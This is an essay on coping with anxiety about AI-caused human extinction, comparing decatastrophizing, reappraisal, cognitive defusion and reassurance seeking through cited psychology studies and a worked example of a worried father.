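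Fear of AI doom is unusual because there is almost no way to reinterpret the deaths of everyone one loves, but there is a lot of room to revise how likely they are. Well-informed people's estimates range from a fraction of 1% to above 95%. Someone desperate for relief will naturally try to lower their own estimate, and they can easily lower it too far because they can nearly always find a respectable reason to do so.

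### Decatastrophizing, step by step

In its September article for KIRO 7, Thriveworks included "challenging negative thoughts" among its suggestions for people anxious about AI. Cognitive therapists do this with a technique called decatastrophizing, in which they question how likely a feared outcome is, how bad it would be and whether the person could cope. The technique usually has five steps, which we can apply to a father of two who keeps thinking, "AI will kill my family within five years."

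He begins by making the prediction precise enough to turn out false: by the end of 2031, AI will have caused the deaths of his partner and both children. The prediction is worded as a certainty, but when he rates how strongly he believes it, he says 40%. He also notices that he is saving for his daughter's university fees, which suggests that part of him expects her to go.

Next the father lists the evidence for and against the prediction. In the column for it, he puts Evan Hubinger's estimate and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In the column against it, he writes that broad groups of researchers and forecasters mostly give between 1% and 10%, on questions that cover the rest of the century or have no deadline. He leaves out repeated posts of the same warning, and also his own dread, since anxiety can make a danger seem likelier. Both columns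 matter because a therapist who helped him list only the evidence against the prediction would be reassuring him rather than examining the thought.

Then he estimates the likelihood, starting from the figure that frightened him. Suppose the chance of extinction is exactly 10% over ten years and the danger is the same in each year. The chance of surviving the first five years is then the square root of 0.9, so the chance of extinction in that time is

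1 − √0.9 = 5.1%

Hubinger said "more than 10%", and the danger may not be spread evenly across the decade. Most of the risk could fall in the first half if the father expects superintelligence within three years, or in the second half if he thinks it is further off. He also gives some weight to the calmer forecasters and settles on 4%, a tenth of his earlier figure, without dismissing anyone's warning. His neighbour, who had never thought about AI and put the chance at one in a million, would have to raise her estimate if she did the same exercise honestly.

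The fourth step is to picture the outcome. Therapists often ask for the worst case, the best case and the most likely one, because anxious people tend to rehearse only the worst. This still helps him. At 4%, by far the most likely future is one in which AI hasn't killed his children and they are five years older, and he may have hardly imagined it.

The method fails at the last step, planning how he would cope, because he would not survive extinction. If he had been afraid of losing his job to AI, he could have worked out how long his savings would last, what else he could do and who would help. He might have concluded that losing his job would be miserable but survivable, and much of the relief in decatastrophizing comes from that discovery.

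Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can still plan for lesser disasters, such as a long disruption to work or power supplies, and decide what to do when the thought of extinction returns at night. But the second plan is for coping with fear, and neither makes extinction more survivable.

### Overestimating the chance and overestimating the harm

Cognitive therapists often summarise their theory of anxiety in a formula associated with the clinical psychologist Paul Salkovskis:

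anxiety = (perceived likelihood × perceived badness) / (perceived ability to cope + perceived chance of rescue)

Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, so the formula only helps find where a fear might be exaggerated. Most fears can be exaggerated in several ways. A woman terrified of fainting in a supermarket may overestimate how likely she is to faint and how badly strangers would treat her, and forget that somebody would fetch her a chair.

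Someone who fears extinction can correct only their estimate of its likelihood, because extinction would be as bad as it seems and neither coping nor rescue would be possible afterwards. The chance that other people will prevent it is already part of that estimate. The formula also suggests why lowering the estimate may bring so little comfort, since even a small likelihood can leave a great deal of anxiety when the denominator is close to zero.

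Some p(doom) estimates also cover futures in which people survive. If the father has been picturing his children's deaths whenever he hears such an estimate, he can still correct his sense of how bad the outcomes it covers would be. But a therapist who tried to persuade him that his children's deaths wouldn't be so terrible would be trying to make him believe something false.

### When the bad news is true

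Therapists have long treated people whose worst fear is realistic. Stirling Moorey, a British psychiatrist, has written about cognitive therapy in adverse circumstances and developed its use for people with cancer. The therapist accepts the facts of the illness and looks for conclusions that the facts don't support. A patient may be right to think "This cancer may kill me," but it doesn't follow that she is no use to her children now, and a therapist can help her see that without disputing the diagnosis.

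People who are afraid of AI draw conclusions of this kind too. A psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety describes an engineer called Alex, who believes that AI will bring either extinction or utopia. He quits his job at a company working on ageing and wonders whether he should bother to exercise or floss his teeth. A therapist could help him without knowing anything about AI. If Alex thinks there is a 30% chance of extinction in the next ten years, he presumably thinks there is a 70% chance that he will still need his teeth. Even if utopia would fix them, he would have to be very sure it was coming to stop flossing now.

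Fear that cancer will return is probably the closest medical parallel. The danger is real, the patient may have to live with it for decades, and therapists can't honestly promise that the cancer won't come back. They can help patients learn which symptoms need a doctor's attention, check their bodies less often and return to plans they have put off. Some also teach defusion, which means seeing a thought as a thought without arguing about whether it is true.

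Some evidence suggests that reappraisal helps even when the feared outcome could happen. Smith, Willroth and colleagues (2021), in *Coping With Health Threats*, cite studies in which newly diagnosed cancer patients and HIV-positive men who used it had less depression and anxiety. These were associations, though, and people who are less depressed may find it easier to think of a hopeful interpretation. These illnesses also differ from an AI catastrophe. An oncologist can tell a patient what happened to thousands of similar patients, but AI experts have no such record to draw on. A dying patient can also write letters to their children or arrange for their care, but in an extinction the children would die too.

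The psychotherapist who describes Alex also describes Bella, an anxious woman who has recently become interested in AI safety. Bella learns that nobody knows for sure how to align very advanced AI, feels that she can do nothing about it, and can't tell whether she has one year left or five. When her therapist treats the fear as irrational, Bella becomes more anxious and feels that even her therapist doesn't understand her. The psychotherapist anonymised and altered every case to protect people's identities, so outsiders can't check Bella's story. Her case is an example of how therapy can go wrong, but it can't show how often that happens.

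Bella's therapist decided the answer before looking at the evidence. Decatastrophizing is supposed to treat the likelihood as an open question, and a client who knows that the head of an alignment team puts it above 10% will notice if the therapist doesn't. Bella's estimate may well be too high, but few therapists know enough about AI to say what it should be. If she takes her therapist's word for it, the next alarming resignation could undo the comfort. Therapists are better placed to ask how she arrived at her estimate, whether she would accept equally good evidence for a lower one, and what she thinks it obliges her to do.

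### Does calming down make people do less?

Fear is unpleasant, but it also gets people to act. Ford and Troy describe a risk-taking game in which people who used reappraisal to reduce their fear made riskier decisions. Reappraisal may leave people worse off later if it makes them comfortable with a danger they could have reduced.

Allison Troy, Amanda Shallcross and Iris Mauss tested a version of this idea in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation* (2013). They measured 170 people's reappraisal ability, recent stress, control over that stress, and depression. People who were better at reappraisal were less depressed if their stress was uncontrollable, but more depressed if they could have changed their situation. The likely explanation for the second result is that people who can ease their distress through reappraisal have less reason to leave a bad job or confront a bad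 landlord. The study was small and couldn't establish cause, although Ford and Troy report that later researchers found the same pattern in daily life.

Politics resembles AI risk more closely, because people have little influence individually but may have a lot together. Ford, Feinberg and colleagues studied 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (2018). In all six samples, those who used reappraisal more, or more successfully, took or intended to take less political action, such as protesting, donating and volunteering. Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar found a similar association in *Political Is Personal* (2026), which followed 1,188 people through the 2024 election.

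The experiments are less worrying. In two of Ford's samples, her team randomly assigned about half of the voters to use reappraisal while watching a two-minute film about Donald Trump's first 100 days in office. These voters felt less upset than the control groups but didn't intend to take less action. They averaged 16.5 and 16.9 for intended action, against 14.9 and 16.6 in the control groups, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

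Ford and colleagues instead emphasise an indirect effect, in which reappraisal made people less upset, and people who were less upset intended to do less. The evidence for the first link is experimental, but the second is a correlation. Committed activists may be angrier and more active without the anger causing all of the activity. In a later project, Ford and Matthew Feinberg tracked more than 1,000 Americans' reactions to daily political news and found the same trade-off between well-being and motivation to act. They then ran experiments that they regard as causal support for it. Ford calls the trade-off "an unfortunate dilemma" in the University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*. The trade-off may well be real, but the 2017 experiments suggest it is not inevitable.

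One thought her team suggested to the voters was that in 20 years, Trump's presidency "will be a blip". A person afraid of extinction can't use this form of distancing, because it assumes that somebody will be alive to look back.

Smith and colleagues followed 1,241 Americans, in two samples, for three months from late February 2020. People who were better at reappraising the COVID-19 outbreak were less afraid of it. Lower fear went with better mental health, but also with slightly less mask-wearing, distancing and other protective behaviour. For each additional point of success at reappraisal (on a scale from 0 to 6), lower fear predicted a drop in protective behaviour (on a scale from 0 to 4) of 0.04 points in the first sample and 0.08 in the second. In the second sample, people who were good at reappraisal were also slightly more careful for reasons unrelated to fear, which cancelled most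 of the drop.

In the large randomised study, Wang and colleagues also found that reappraisal had no significant effect on people's intentions to stay at home or wash their hands. They did not measure behaviour. They told participants that fear is sometimes useful and that they should reduce only the emotions they found unhelpful, which may have helped preserve those intentions. A person trying to calm down about AI could give themselves the same instruction.

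Reappraisal can also increase pleasant emotions instead of reducing fear. Smith and colleagues found that people who used it to feel more gratitude, love or inspiration had better mental health and were no less careful, although in the stricter analyses these emotions predicted neither outcome. Somebody worried about AI might think about the people who have given up well-paid jobs to work on the problem, and can do so without believing that the problem is any smaller.

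### Is one person's influence large enough to matter?

Whether the loss of motivation matters for AI depends on how much the frightened person could have done. Suppose they could write to politicians and give money, and that this would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. The figure is invented, and for some people the true one may be zero. On average, this would save 0.000000004 of a life in a family of four, which is far too little to count as protecting them, but eight lives in a world of eight billion people.

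Nearly everybody has almost no control over the threat AI poses to their own family, and Troy's results suggest that skill at reappraisal goes with better mental health when people have little control over the source of their stress. A nurse or a bus driver who lies awake over extinction isn't keeping their children any safer. AI risk is partly controllable as a public problem, though, because governments respond to large numbers of people. If millions of voters calmed themselves in the same month, politicians would probably feel less pressure to regulate AI companies, even if no single voter made a detectable difference.

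A few people have far more influence. An engineer who can delay an unsafe release, or an official who drafts the rules for such releases, is in a situation more like the controllable ones that Troy studied. If they use reappraisal to get rid of a justified fear, everyone else could suffer the consequences. They have the strongest reason to ask, before they calm down, whether they could do something about the danger.

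But fear isn't the only thing that makes people act, and more fear doesn't always lead to more action. Bella was very frightened and felt she could do nothing. The studies of politics and COVID-19 mostly recruited students and people who take surveys online, so they provide little evidence about people whose fear has stopped them sleeping or working. Some of those people might do more if they were less afraid.

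The father from the earlier example can largely avoid the trade-off by deciding what to do before he tries to feel better. With an estimate of 4%, he might think it worth giving £20 a month to an AI safety organisation and writing to his member of parliament when a relevant bill comes up. If he sets up the payment and puts the bill in his calendar, he no longer needs to stay frightened to do either.

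## Should therapy dispute a realistic fear or loosen its hold?

The father who cut his estimate from 40% to 4% may still wake at three in the morning thinking, "AI will kill my children." He has already weighed the evidence and set up his monthly payment, so it isn't clear what else he can do. He could go through the evidence again, or he could stop arguing with the thought, on the theory that it can come to affect him less even if it is likely or true. Therapists disagree about which approach works better, and most of what they know comes from people whose fears were exaggerated.

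### What keeps a frightening thought powerful?

Cognitive therapists hold that events trigger automatic thoughts and these thoughts trigger emotions, so correcting a distorted thought should ease the emotion. They call this cognitive restructuring, or simply disputing. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* lists four steps: the client identifies the thought, works out how it is distorted, challenges the distortion and rebuts the thought. The father's decatastrophizing was one version of this.

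Therapists who practise acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) think the trouble is that a person has become entangled with the thought, which they call fusion. A fused person reacts to "AI will kill my children" as though it were the event itself, and may spend a whole evening trying to make the thought go away. ACT therapists teach defusion so that people can have the thought and still get on with what matters to them. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy to Increase Resilience in Chronic Pain Patients*, a clinical guideline, the therapist compares thoughts to a waterfall. Patients can stand under it and be swept away, or stand behind it and watch the water fall.

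Metacognitive therapists focus on what people believe about worrying. *Managing Worrying About Worrying with Metacognitive Restructuring Versus Metacognitive Defusion* (Zettle, Quan and Larson, 2026) distinguishes ordinary worries, such as "Someone will break into my house," from worries about worry, such as "My worrying is dangerous for me." The father may well have both kinds. If he believes that he can't stop thinking about AI once he starts, a metacognitive therapist would dispute that belief and not his beliefs about AI. For example, the therapist might give him anagrams to solve and then ask whether thoughts of AI had kept him from concentrating.

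This approach is attractive when the fear is realistic, because the therapist needs no opinion about AI. The father can't test whether AI will cause extinction, but he can find out in ten minutes whether he is able to turn his attention elsewhere. Zettle and colleagues cite research in which more people with generalised anxiety disorder had recovered nine years after metacognitive therapy than after traditional cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). But they also quote a judgement that there isn't yet enough evidence to list either metacognitive therapy or ACT as an empirically supported treatment for the disorder.

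### Disputing and defusing the same thought

Disputing the fear lowered the father's estimate. This also affects his plans, because saving for his daughter's university fees makes much more sense at a 4% chance of catastrophe than at 40%. But his relief depends on the evidence. If a researcher resigned next month with persuasive new reasons for alarm, the father might have to raise his estimate to 10%, and much of the fear could return.

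An ACT therapist would have started with the same thought but never asked how likely it was. The therapist might have asked him to say "AI will kill my children," and then "I am having the thought that AI will kill my children." The second sentence is true whatever AI does, because it describes what he is thinking at three in the morning. He can observe that thought without working out what will happen by 2031.

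In another exercise, rapid word repetition, the father would pick the word that upsets him most, perhaps "extinction", and say it aloud as fast as he could for up to 30 seconds, until it sounded mostly like noise. Therapists often demonstrate this with the word "milk". Masuda, Hayes and colleagues (2004) tested the technique, by then about ninety years old, on thoughts such as "I am too fat" in *Cognitive defusion and self-relevant negative thoughts*.

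Therapists also ask people to say a thought very slowly, sing it or say it in a cartoon voice. These exercises suit someone who calls himself an idiot all day. A parent might reasonably refuse to sing about the deaths of his children, so starting the thought with "I am having the thought that" is probably better for him.

If defusion worked, the father could notice the thought and go back to sleep, and another alarming resignation might disturb him less. But he would still put the chance of AI killing his family at 40%, because nobody had asked him to check that estimate.

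### What happened when researchers compared them

Studies that directly compare the two approaches have examined thoughts other than realistic fears, mostly self-criticism. Deacon, Fawzy and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive defusion versus cognitive restructuring in the treatment of negative self-referential thoughts*, recruited people distressed by thoughts about their body shape, taught them either disputing or word repetition, and asked them to practise at home for a week. Both groups improved substantially, and the benefit spread well beyond the thoughts they had practised on.

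Defusion did better than disputing in a five-day experiment by Larsson, Hooper and colleagues (2015), reported in *Using brief cognitive restructuring and cognitive defusion techniques*. Participants managed one negative thought of their own by disputing it, by using defusion, or without any instructions. The defusion group ended up believing the thought less and feeling more comfortable with it than either of the other groups. They also had the thought less often, while its frequency stayed the same in the disputing group and rose in the group without instructions. However, participants learned their technique from only about 600 words of material, according to Levin, Haeger and colleagues in *Comparing cognitive defusion and cognitive restructuring delivered through a mobile app*. A cognitive therapist could fairly object that this was a poor test of disputing, which normally depends on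 a long conversation.

Levin and colleagues randomly assigned 87 very self-critical adults to an app that taught defusion, an app that taught them to dispute their thoughts, or a waiting list for two weeks. The two apps reduced self-criticism and distress about equally, although defusion beat the waiting list on more measures than disputing did.

In the newest comparison, Zettle and colleagues worked with 55 students troubled by their own worrying. Each student had one session of about 20 minutes on a belief such as "When I start worrying, I cannot stop." In the disputing sessions, therapists weighed the evidence with the students and asked, for example, why nobody lists worrying as a leading cause of death if it is so dangerous. Students rated the belief from 0 to 100 before and after the session.

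| Average rating | Disputing, before | Disputing, after | Defusion, before | Defusion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much they believed it | 75 | 32 | 82 | 49 |
| How much it distressed them | 72 | 28 | 76 | 37 |
| How willing they were to have it | 34 | 57 | 40 | 53 |

Both groups improved on every measure, by amounts that didn't differ significantly. The students who disputed the belief did end up believing it less, the opposite of Larsson's result. Disputing may have had an advantage here because the belief was easy to test on the spot. The study had no untreated group, and the students gave their second ratings straight after the session to the person who had just tried to help them, so some of the improvement may be due to politeness or a placebo effect.

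Arch, Eifert and colleagues (2012) ran a much longer trial with 128 patients who had diagnosed anxiety disorders, reported in *Randomized Clinical Trial of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CBT)*. Patients had up to twelve weekly sessions of either CBT or ACT, and both groups improved by similar amounts. A year after starting, patients who had completed ACT had less severe disorders than those who had completed CBT, but the CBT group reported a better quality of life. A third of all patients missed at least some of the sessions, which makes the comparison of those who finished less reliable. The trial also can't isolate the effect of defusion, because both treatments included exposure, in which patients deliberately face what they fear.

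*A systematic review and meta-analysis of acceptance- and mindfulness-based interventions* combined three trials of ACT and CBT for anxiety disorders, with 176 patients in total. CBT did better by 0.13 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from a small advantage for ACT to a moderate one for CBT. So a frightened person has little reason to choose one over the other for greater anxiety relief.

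ACT also seems to help people whose fear is realistic. *Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 randomised trials with 711 cancer patients and found that ACT reduced their distress. The therapy evidently doesn't require the feared event to be unlikely. But these patients received the whole therapy, which also helps people decide what they value and act on it, so defusion may have contributed only part of the benefit.

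### Does defusion really leave the estimate alone?

The main advantage of defusion for a realistic fear is supposed to be its honesty. A therapist who teaches defusion makes no claim about AI, and so can't mislead a client about AI. Bella, whose therapist upset her by treating her fear of AI as irrational, could have learned to say "I am having the thought that we have a year left" without anyone telling her the thought was wrong.

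In experiments, loosening a thought's hold through defusion also weakened belief in it. Oppo, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Defusion techniques on self-referential thought in laboratory-based experimental research*, combined 12 studies with 659 participants, none of them patients. Defusion reduced the discomfort of a negative thought by 1.12 standard deviations and its believability by 1.04. Word repetition reduced believability about twice as much as other exercises did. Zettle and colleagues measured believability by asking students, "How much do you believe this to be true?" The average answer fell from 82 to 49 after defusion, although nobody had offered the students any evidence.

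Suppose a woman who gives extinction from AI a 10% chance repeats the word "doom" aloud for half a minute and then finds that 3% seems about right. The word would lose its meaning just as quickly whether or not AI was about to kill everyone, so the exercise provides no evidence about the risk (its Bayes factor is 1) and gives her no reason to change her estimate.

These ratings may measure how true a thought feels, which can differ from how likely a person would say it is after some reflection. Levin and colleagues report that in Deacon's study, disputing thoughts did more to change how accurate people considered them, while defusion did more to make them seem unimportant. That is roughly what the theory predicts. These experiments also used thoughts like "I am too fat," to which few people assign a probability. A person who has already written down "4% by the end of 2031" may be less likely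 to drift from that estimate, and can at least check the note afterwards to see if they have.

A lower estimate after defusion might be more accurate if fear had raised the earlier one, but it might also be less accurate. The person would need to recheck the evidence to find out.

### Objections to loosening the thought's hold

Defusion can turn into avoidance. Each time the father remembers that he promised to write to his member of parliament, he could tell himself that he is only having the thought that AI is dangerous, and let the thought pass. ACT therapists would call this a misuse of defusion. In the trial by Arch and colleagues, therapists encouraged patients to act on their values instead of spending their time managing anxiety, so they would want to know whether he had written the letter.

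The guideline on chronic pain adds that fusion and defusion are both useful when people can switch between them. Someone who smells smoke should take the thought "The house is on fire" literally. An engineer testing a new model should probably also take the thought "This one may be unsafe to release" literally at work, even if defusion would help her sleep.

Defusion can also leave an inflated estimate uncorrected, which is a serious drawback. A man who calmly believes his family has a 40% chance of dying within five years might give up his career to spend the time with them. That could be a loving and sensible decision if the risk were 40%. But if the evidence supported only 4%, he would have given up his career largely because of a mistake, and his calm would have made the mistake harder to notice. An underestimate can survive in the same way. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million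 and dismisses every worrying report as "just a thought" will never find out that they are wrong.

Cognitive therapists reply that good disputing tests a belief without fixing the answer beforehand. In *Preliminary findings on processes of change and moderators for cognitive defusion*, Levin, Krafft and colleagues (2021) describe the aim of disputing as making thoughts more coherent with reality, which could in principle make them gloomier. In *Longitudinal treatment mediation of traditional cognitive behavioral therapy*, Arch, Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues (2012) describe how patients in the CBT group practised this. After facing something they feared, the patients asked themselves whether the catastrophe had come true, whether they had survived the distress, and whether the fear had faded with repetition.

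This is a good defence of disputing in general, but it is weaker for fears about AI. A man afraid of collapsing in a lift can test his fear by riding in one, whereas the father can only weigh other people's arguments, and his children's survival so far is very little evidence about 2031. The four steps listed earlier are also harder to defend than the principle, because a client who has to find the distortion and then rebut the thought will struggle if the thought isn't distorted. Once the father has honestly reached 4%, he can only rebut the estimate itself, and he would need new evidence to do that.

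The two methods may be less different in practice than in theory. Arch and colleagues followed 67 of the patients in their trial and asked them every other session how much they believed their anxious thoughts and feelings. A drop in that belief predicted less worry at the end of both therapies, more strongly in CBT. This may be because a person has to stop treating "AI will kill my children" as a fact before they can examine it as a hypothesis. *Artificial intelligence, the magic circle, and CBT* also cites evidence that people often use both methods at around the same time when they are upset.

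The father can therefore use both, at different times. Disputing makes sense when he first estimates the risk and again when he learns something new. If the thought returns at night without new evidence, he has nothing to dispute, and defusion is a better fit.

### People who stay steady with a high estimate

A few people who think catastrophe is likely have described how they cope with that belief. Their accounts show that a high estimate doesn't always ruin a person's life, but they can't show that the coping methods work. People who cope badly are less likely to write about it, and nobody knows how these writers would have felt without their methods.

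Yudkowsky, who puts his p(doom) above 95%, published *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* in December 2025. As a writer, he says, he recognises going mad as the end of the world approaches as a stock plot, and he declines to act it out. This is a little like defusion, because he treats the urge to fall apart as a script from his culture rather than an instruction. He also thinks people shouldn't make the end of the world a story about themselves. His last method is "a fiat decision to stay sane".

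In his replies to readers, Yudkowsky insists that making a plan is different from making a prediction. Someone getting out of bed pictures themselves standing up and then does it, without first estimating their chance of success. He treats his decision to stay sane as a plan of this kind, so although it may sound like wishful thinking, it doesn't require him to become more hopeful about AI.

Yudkowsky expects that hardly anyone will be able to reproduce his methods. One reader of his essay had found similar advice helpful for being less melodramatic. Another had no plans to go insane but was still "pretty anxious about everyone dying". The essay is of limited help with that anxiety because it is mainly about continuing to think and behave sensibly, which a person can do while feeling dreadful. A third reader suspected that people rarely go mad when they expect disaster. If so, Yudkowsky's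 methods may have done little to keep him sane.

Gretta Duleba worked as a therapist before she joined Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In her speech *For every ailment under the sun*, she recommends separating what one can control from what one can't, and she puts most of the danger from AI in the second group. She has three children and says that when she faces the possibility that their lives will be cut short, she can barely breathe. But she has noticed that the pain peaks and then recedes, and that afterwards she and her children are still there. She tells her listeners to keep improving their own corner of the world and not to feel guilty about enjoying themselves.

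Duleba still lets herself grieve for a while, then sets the grief aside and comes back to it later. She says she hasn't completely solved the problem even for herself. Like Yudkowsky, she works on the danger she fears. People who can do something about a threat may find it easier to accept the parts they can't control, but a bus driver with the same estimate of the risk wouldn't have that opportunity.

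Her advice also depends on the estimate more than it first appears to. In an earlier essay, *Another Way to Be Okay*, she describes grieving by picturing the future she had hoped for and then the one she now believes in. A father who did this with an uncorrected estimate of 40% would mourn children who will very probably be fine if the better estimate of 4% is right. She also suggests mixing work and play now instead of putting off the reward for decades. She thinks this is probably good advice in any case, but how far to take it surely depends on how likely one is to live through those decades.

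Duleba wrote the essay for people who already believed in doom, and did not debate whether they were right. One such reader replied that they agreed with much of it and were "still not okay". They envied their wife, who as far as they knew had never heard of any of this, and craved the same ignorance. They were thinking of leaving the forum for good.

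## When do checking the news and seeking reassurance keep fear going?

Duleba's unhappy reader wanted to leave the forum and know less, but in 2023 a content writer tried to learn more, and described the result on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*. At first she worried that ChatGPT would take her job. Her employer told staff that people would keep writing the content "for now", which didn't comfort her much, so she set out to learn as much as she could. An interview with Geoffrey Hinton then made her wonder whether AI would kill her. She looked for somebody less bleak, but came across Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic than Hinton.

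She then spent a month looking for an article that would tell her what "most experts" believed. She found the surveys and thought their low estimates were reassuring, if anything, but couldn't reconcile them with the views of experienced experts who considered doom almost inevitable. By the time she wrote, she was spending every free second collecting timelines and p(doom) figures, which she compared to getting "diagnoses from about 30 different doctors". Her friends and family found the subject ridiculous. She was struggling to save money or look for a job she liked, because she thought she might not live to benefit.

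The replies were kind and often practical. Commenters told her to limit her research to part of each day and to see friends who were good at distracting her. One had read about the invasion of Ukraine in the same way, and felt better after turning general dread into concrete questions, such as which events would come before a nuclear strike.

Another commenter, who was not persuaded that the risk was high, warned her that the forum's members were an unrepresentative group to ask. The commenter said it was a bit like going to a Bible study for help with religious doubt and thoughts of Hell. People had joined the forum partly because its arguments appealed to them, and members who cared about other things mostly stayed out of discussions of AI. The warning is sound, though AI enthusiasts would have been just as unrepresentative. The commenter also suggested a therapist for the rumination and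 helplessness, which "aren't required responses to any beliefs about existential risk".

But she had also asked how worried everyone was, so she received more opinions about the risk. Someone with a master's degree in machine learning told her that extinction from AI was plausible, as was extinction from supervolcanoes, and others then argued about the odds for supervolcanoes. She thanked them all and said they had helped her think, though it's hard to know whether it was their opinions or their kindness that helped.

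### How the cycle works

Her account contains the cycle that therapists describe in people who check too much. It begins with a doubt, such as whether AI will kill her. The doubt is unpleasant, so she searches. She finds a survey with a median estimate of 5% and feels a little better. Then she remembers a famous researcher who disagrees, or wonders whether the survey was any good, and the doubt returns.

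The relief of finding reassurance makes the next search more likely. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement: a person repeats an action because it took away something unpleasant. This happens whether or not the reassuring information was true. A terrifying result may not break the habit either, since it gives the person a stronger reason to look for something reassuring.

Searching also keeps her from learning what would have happened if she had left the question open. Patients in exposure therapy refrain from whatever usually relieves their fear, then compare what they predicted with what happened. Someone who looks for an answer within seconds never makes that comparison. If the content writer had waited, she might have learned that she could eat dinner and go to bed without knowing whether AI was safe. People whose fear is realistic can learn this too, because it doesn't require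 evidence that AI is safe.

Psychologists use the term "intolerance of uncertainty" for a tendency to find not knowing hard to bear, even when the danger is small. Michel Dugas put it at the centre of a model of generalised anxiety disorder, and Nicholas Carleton has argued that fear of the unknown may underlie many kinds of anxiety. If they are right, this helps explain why lowering an estimate can bring so little peace. A person who lowers her estimate from 20% to 5% still doesn't know whether AI will kill her family. To be sure they are safe, she would need an estimate of 0%, which nobody can honestly give her.

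### What people get from reassurance

Paul Salkovskis, the psychologist associated with the anxiety formula, regards reassurance seeking as checking done partly by other people. The person may also be passing on responsibility, because a doctor who said nothing was wrong will be to blame if something is. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) reports interviews with ten people with severe health anxiety and ten with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts drive people to repeat actions that relieve their distress. Eight in each group sought reassurance every day.

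All ten people with OCD usually felt better when they got reassurance, but only half of those with health anxiety did. The relief was brief in both groups. One woman would leave the consulting room thinking "oh thank goodness" and almost at once remember something else she should have asked. Six of the people with OCD said they sought reassurance because they wanted certainty. Nobody with health anxiety gave that reason, and half of them mainly wanted to feel better, so intolerance of uncertainty probably doesn't explain every case of reassurance seeking.

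Halldorsson and Salkovskis distinguish reassurance from support. Someone who wants reassurance asks about the threat ("Do you think AI will kill us?"), while someone who wants support asks for help with the distress ("I'm having a bad night, will you sit with me?"). A partner can honestly give support however likely they think AI catastrophe is. Seven of the ten people with health anxiety in their study couldn't think of a time they had asked for support, and five of them saw no difference between the two.

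Twenty interviews can't establish that reassurance makes anxiety worse in the long run. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* provides a little evidence from people in real danger. Patients' anxiety fell straight after their first consultation, but the fall was unrelated to how much or what kind of reassurance the doctor gave. Patients whose doctors reassured them by setting out a plan tended to become more anxious over the following week. Because the researchers only observed the consultations, they couldn't tell whether the plan gave patients more to worry about or doctors offered plans to patients who were going to worry anyway.

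### Experiments on checking

The best experimental evidence comes from *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), in which Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt asked healthy volunteers to turn three of six virtual gas rings on and off with a computer mouse and then check them. The volunteers reported which rings they had checked and how much they trusted their memory. Half of them then repeated the task about twenty times with different rings, while the others did the same with virtual light bulbs. Finally, everyone checked the gas rings again and answered the same questions.

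The people who had kept checking the stove remembered the last check about as accurately as before, but less vividly, and they trusted their memory much less. Van den Hout and Kindt argue that this happens because a repeated action becomes automatic, so people take in less of what they see and have little to remember.

Van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2017), in *OCD-like checking in the lab*, combined 28 experiments of this kind and found that repeated checking lowered confidence in memory by 0.89 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.34. Abbasi Jondani, Yazdkhasti and Abedi (2023), in *Memory confidence and memory accuracy deterioration following repeated checking*, covered 2,180 people and found drops of 0.87 in confidence and 0.21 in accuracy. In their analysis, more checks were associated with lower confidence but not with lower accuracy. Unlike the earlier team, they also found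 signs that some unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished, so the true effects may be somewhat smaller.

Checking can make people distrust their memory, and that distrust can in turn lead to more checking. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes an experiment in which Carrie Cuttler and her colleagues undermined people's confidence in their memory, which gave them more doubts and stronger urges to check.

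How far this applies to AI is uncertain. The volunteers were remembering what they had done to a stove, which has a right answer, whereas a person checking p(doom) is weighing other people's opinions about the future. I suspect repeated checking affects memory for reasons in a similar way. Someone who has gone over the case for doom twenty times in a month may remember that she settled on 5% but not why, and then she has to go over the case again.

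### Does doomscrolling cause anxiety?

Doomscrolling means continuing to read distressing material online and finding it hard to stop. Li and Yin (2026), in *Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults*, combined twelve estimates of its correlation with anxiety and got 0.35. Differences in doomscrolling therefore account for about 12% of the variation in anxiety (0.35 squared). Most of the studies questioned people only once, so the correlation may exist because anxious people read more bad news. Li and Yin rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

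Experiments can separate cause from effect, and their results are milder. Buchanan, Aknin and colleagues (2021), in *Brief exposure to social media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, randomly assigned 299 people to read a Twitter feed of pandemic news for at least two minutes, read one about acts of kindness during the pandemic, or read nothing. On a five-point scale, pleasant feelings averaged 2.38 after the news and 2.74 in people who had read nothing. Unpleasant feelings didn't differ significantly. A second experiment, which used a video of about four minutes and included 603 people, had similar results, except that the news also made people less optimistic. A few minutes of bad news evidently made people less cheerful, but the experiments don't show that it made them more afraid, and they didn't test hours of compulsive reading.

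*The Mental Health Impact of Daily News Exposure During the COVID-19 Pandemic* followed people daily. On days when they took in more pandemic news, they worried more about the pandemic, and this was linked to more worry in general. But more news was also linked to more optimism about the pandemic on the same day, which was linked to less worry the next day. News can evidently raise or lower worry, depending on the story and perhaps on the reader.

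### Recalculation as a ritual

The International OCD Foundation's *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (2026) lists compulsively checking the news to see whether a feared event has happened as an example of seeking reassurance online. It also cites a study suggesting that people turn to the internet when they feel ashamed or fear that others will judge them. The content writer's friends laughed at her fears, which gave her good reason to search online rather than talk to them.

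Recalibration can become part of the same habit, and it is harder to recognise because it looks conscientious. Suppose the father recalculates his estimate after every headline. He reads an alarming article that is weak evidence for doom, with a Bayes factor of 1.1, and goes from 4% to 4.4%. He has done nothing wrong so far, but he has gained very little.

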